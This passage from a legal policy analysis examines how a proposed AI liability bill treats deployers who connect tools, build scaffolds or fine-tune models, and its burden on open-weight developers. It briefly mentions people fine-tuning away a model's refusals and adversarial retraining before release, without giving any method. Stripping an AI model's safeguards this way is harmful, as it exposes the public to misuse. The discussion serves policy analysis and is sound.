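With tools, a court would first have to decide whether connecting one modifies the model at all. Connecting a tool leaves the weights unchanged, so the court might conclude that the deployer had altered only the system. The developer might cite Llama's behaviour in the simulated bank to argue that the model was modified. But if the developer's documentation explains how to connect tools, the exclusion for documented uses would probably apply. The developer would also find it hard to call the change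 unforeseeable now that researchers have published results like these.

A scaffold can have effects that are harder to predict, as map-reduce did on Opus and Llama. A developer could plausibly say that it had not foreseen how an unusual scaffold would affect its model. The final exclusion would still be a problem, because it depends on whether the developer should have expected the modification, not the result. Anyone who offers a model through an API should expect customers to write software that calls it repeatedly.

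Even an alteration that met all these tests might not free the developer from liability. The bill requires the alteration to be "the" proximate cause of the harm, whereas the rule on joint liability requires only "a" proximate cause. If the harm came partly from the alteration and partly from a fault in the original model, a court could decide that the exception did not apply.

A developer that remains the manufacturer can still win the case. Suppose a state had passed the bill and the scalded tenant from the hot-water example sued there. The developer could not avoid liability by blaming the other company's prompt or missing cut-off valve, but the tenant would still have to show that the model was defective. If it was, and the missing valve was also a proximate cause, both companies would be liable. A test based on a change of purpose, like the European rule for high-risk systems, would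 shift responsibility to deployers more often.

### Developers who release their weights

The bill burdens open-weight developers most. A frontier developer that releases weights that enable a harmful deployment is a manufacturer of the resulting model, as is any frontier developer that later makes it more capable. The original developer could rarely argue that fine-tuning away the model's refusals was unforeseeable. The AI LEAD Act has a similar effect. Even if a licence forbids users to remove safeguards, the developer should reasonably anticipate that some will.

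One argument for such a rule is that a developer can control the weights only until it publishes them, and the person who later misuses them may be impossible to find or unable to pay. If the developer is not responsible either, it can choose the riskier form of release and leave the public with the losses.

But several of the factors for judging a defect, including access limits, monitoring after release and the ability to update or withdraw the model, depend on the developer still having control. An open-weight developer has no such control over copies on other people's computers, so it might lose a case that a hosted developer with an identical model would win. That risk would lead some developers to stop publishing weights, including weights that had done little harm and that small deployers could run without sending clients' records to another company.

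A state could soften the rule by comparing an open-weight developer's conduct with what it could have done before release, such as retraining the model the way an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. As written, the bill would apply to any harm after it took effect, "regardless of when" the developer released the model. A developer could therefore be liable for weights it published before the law existed and cannot take back.
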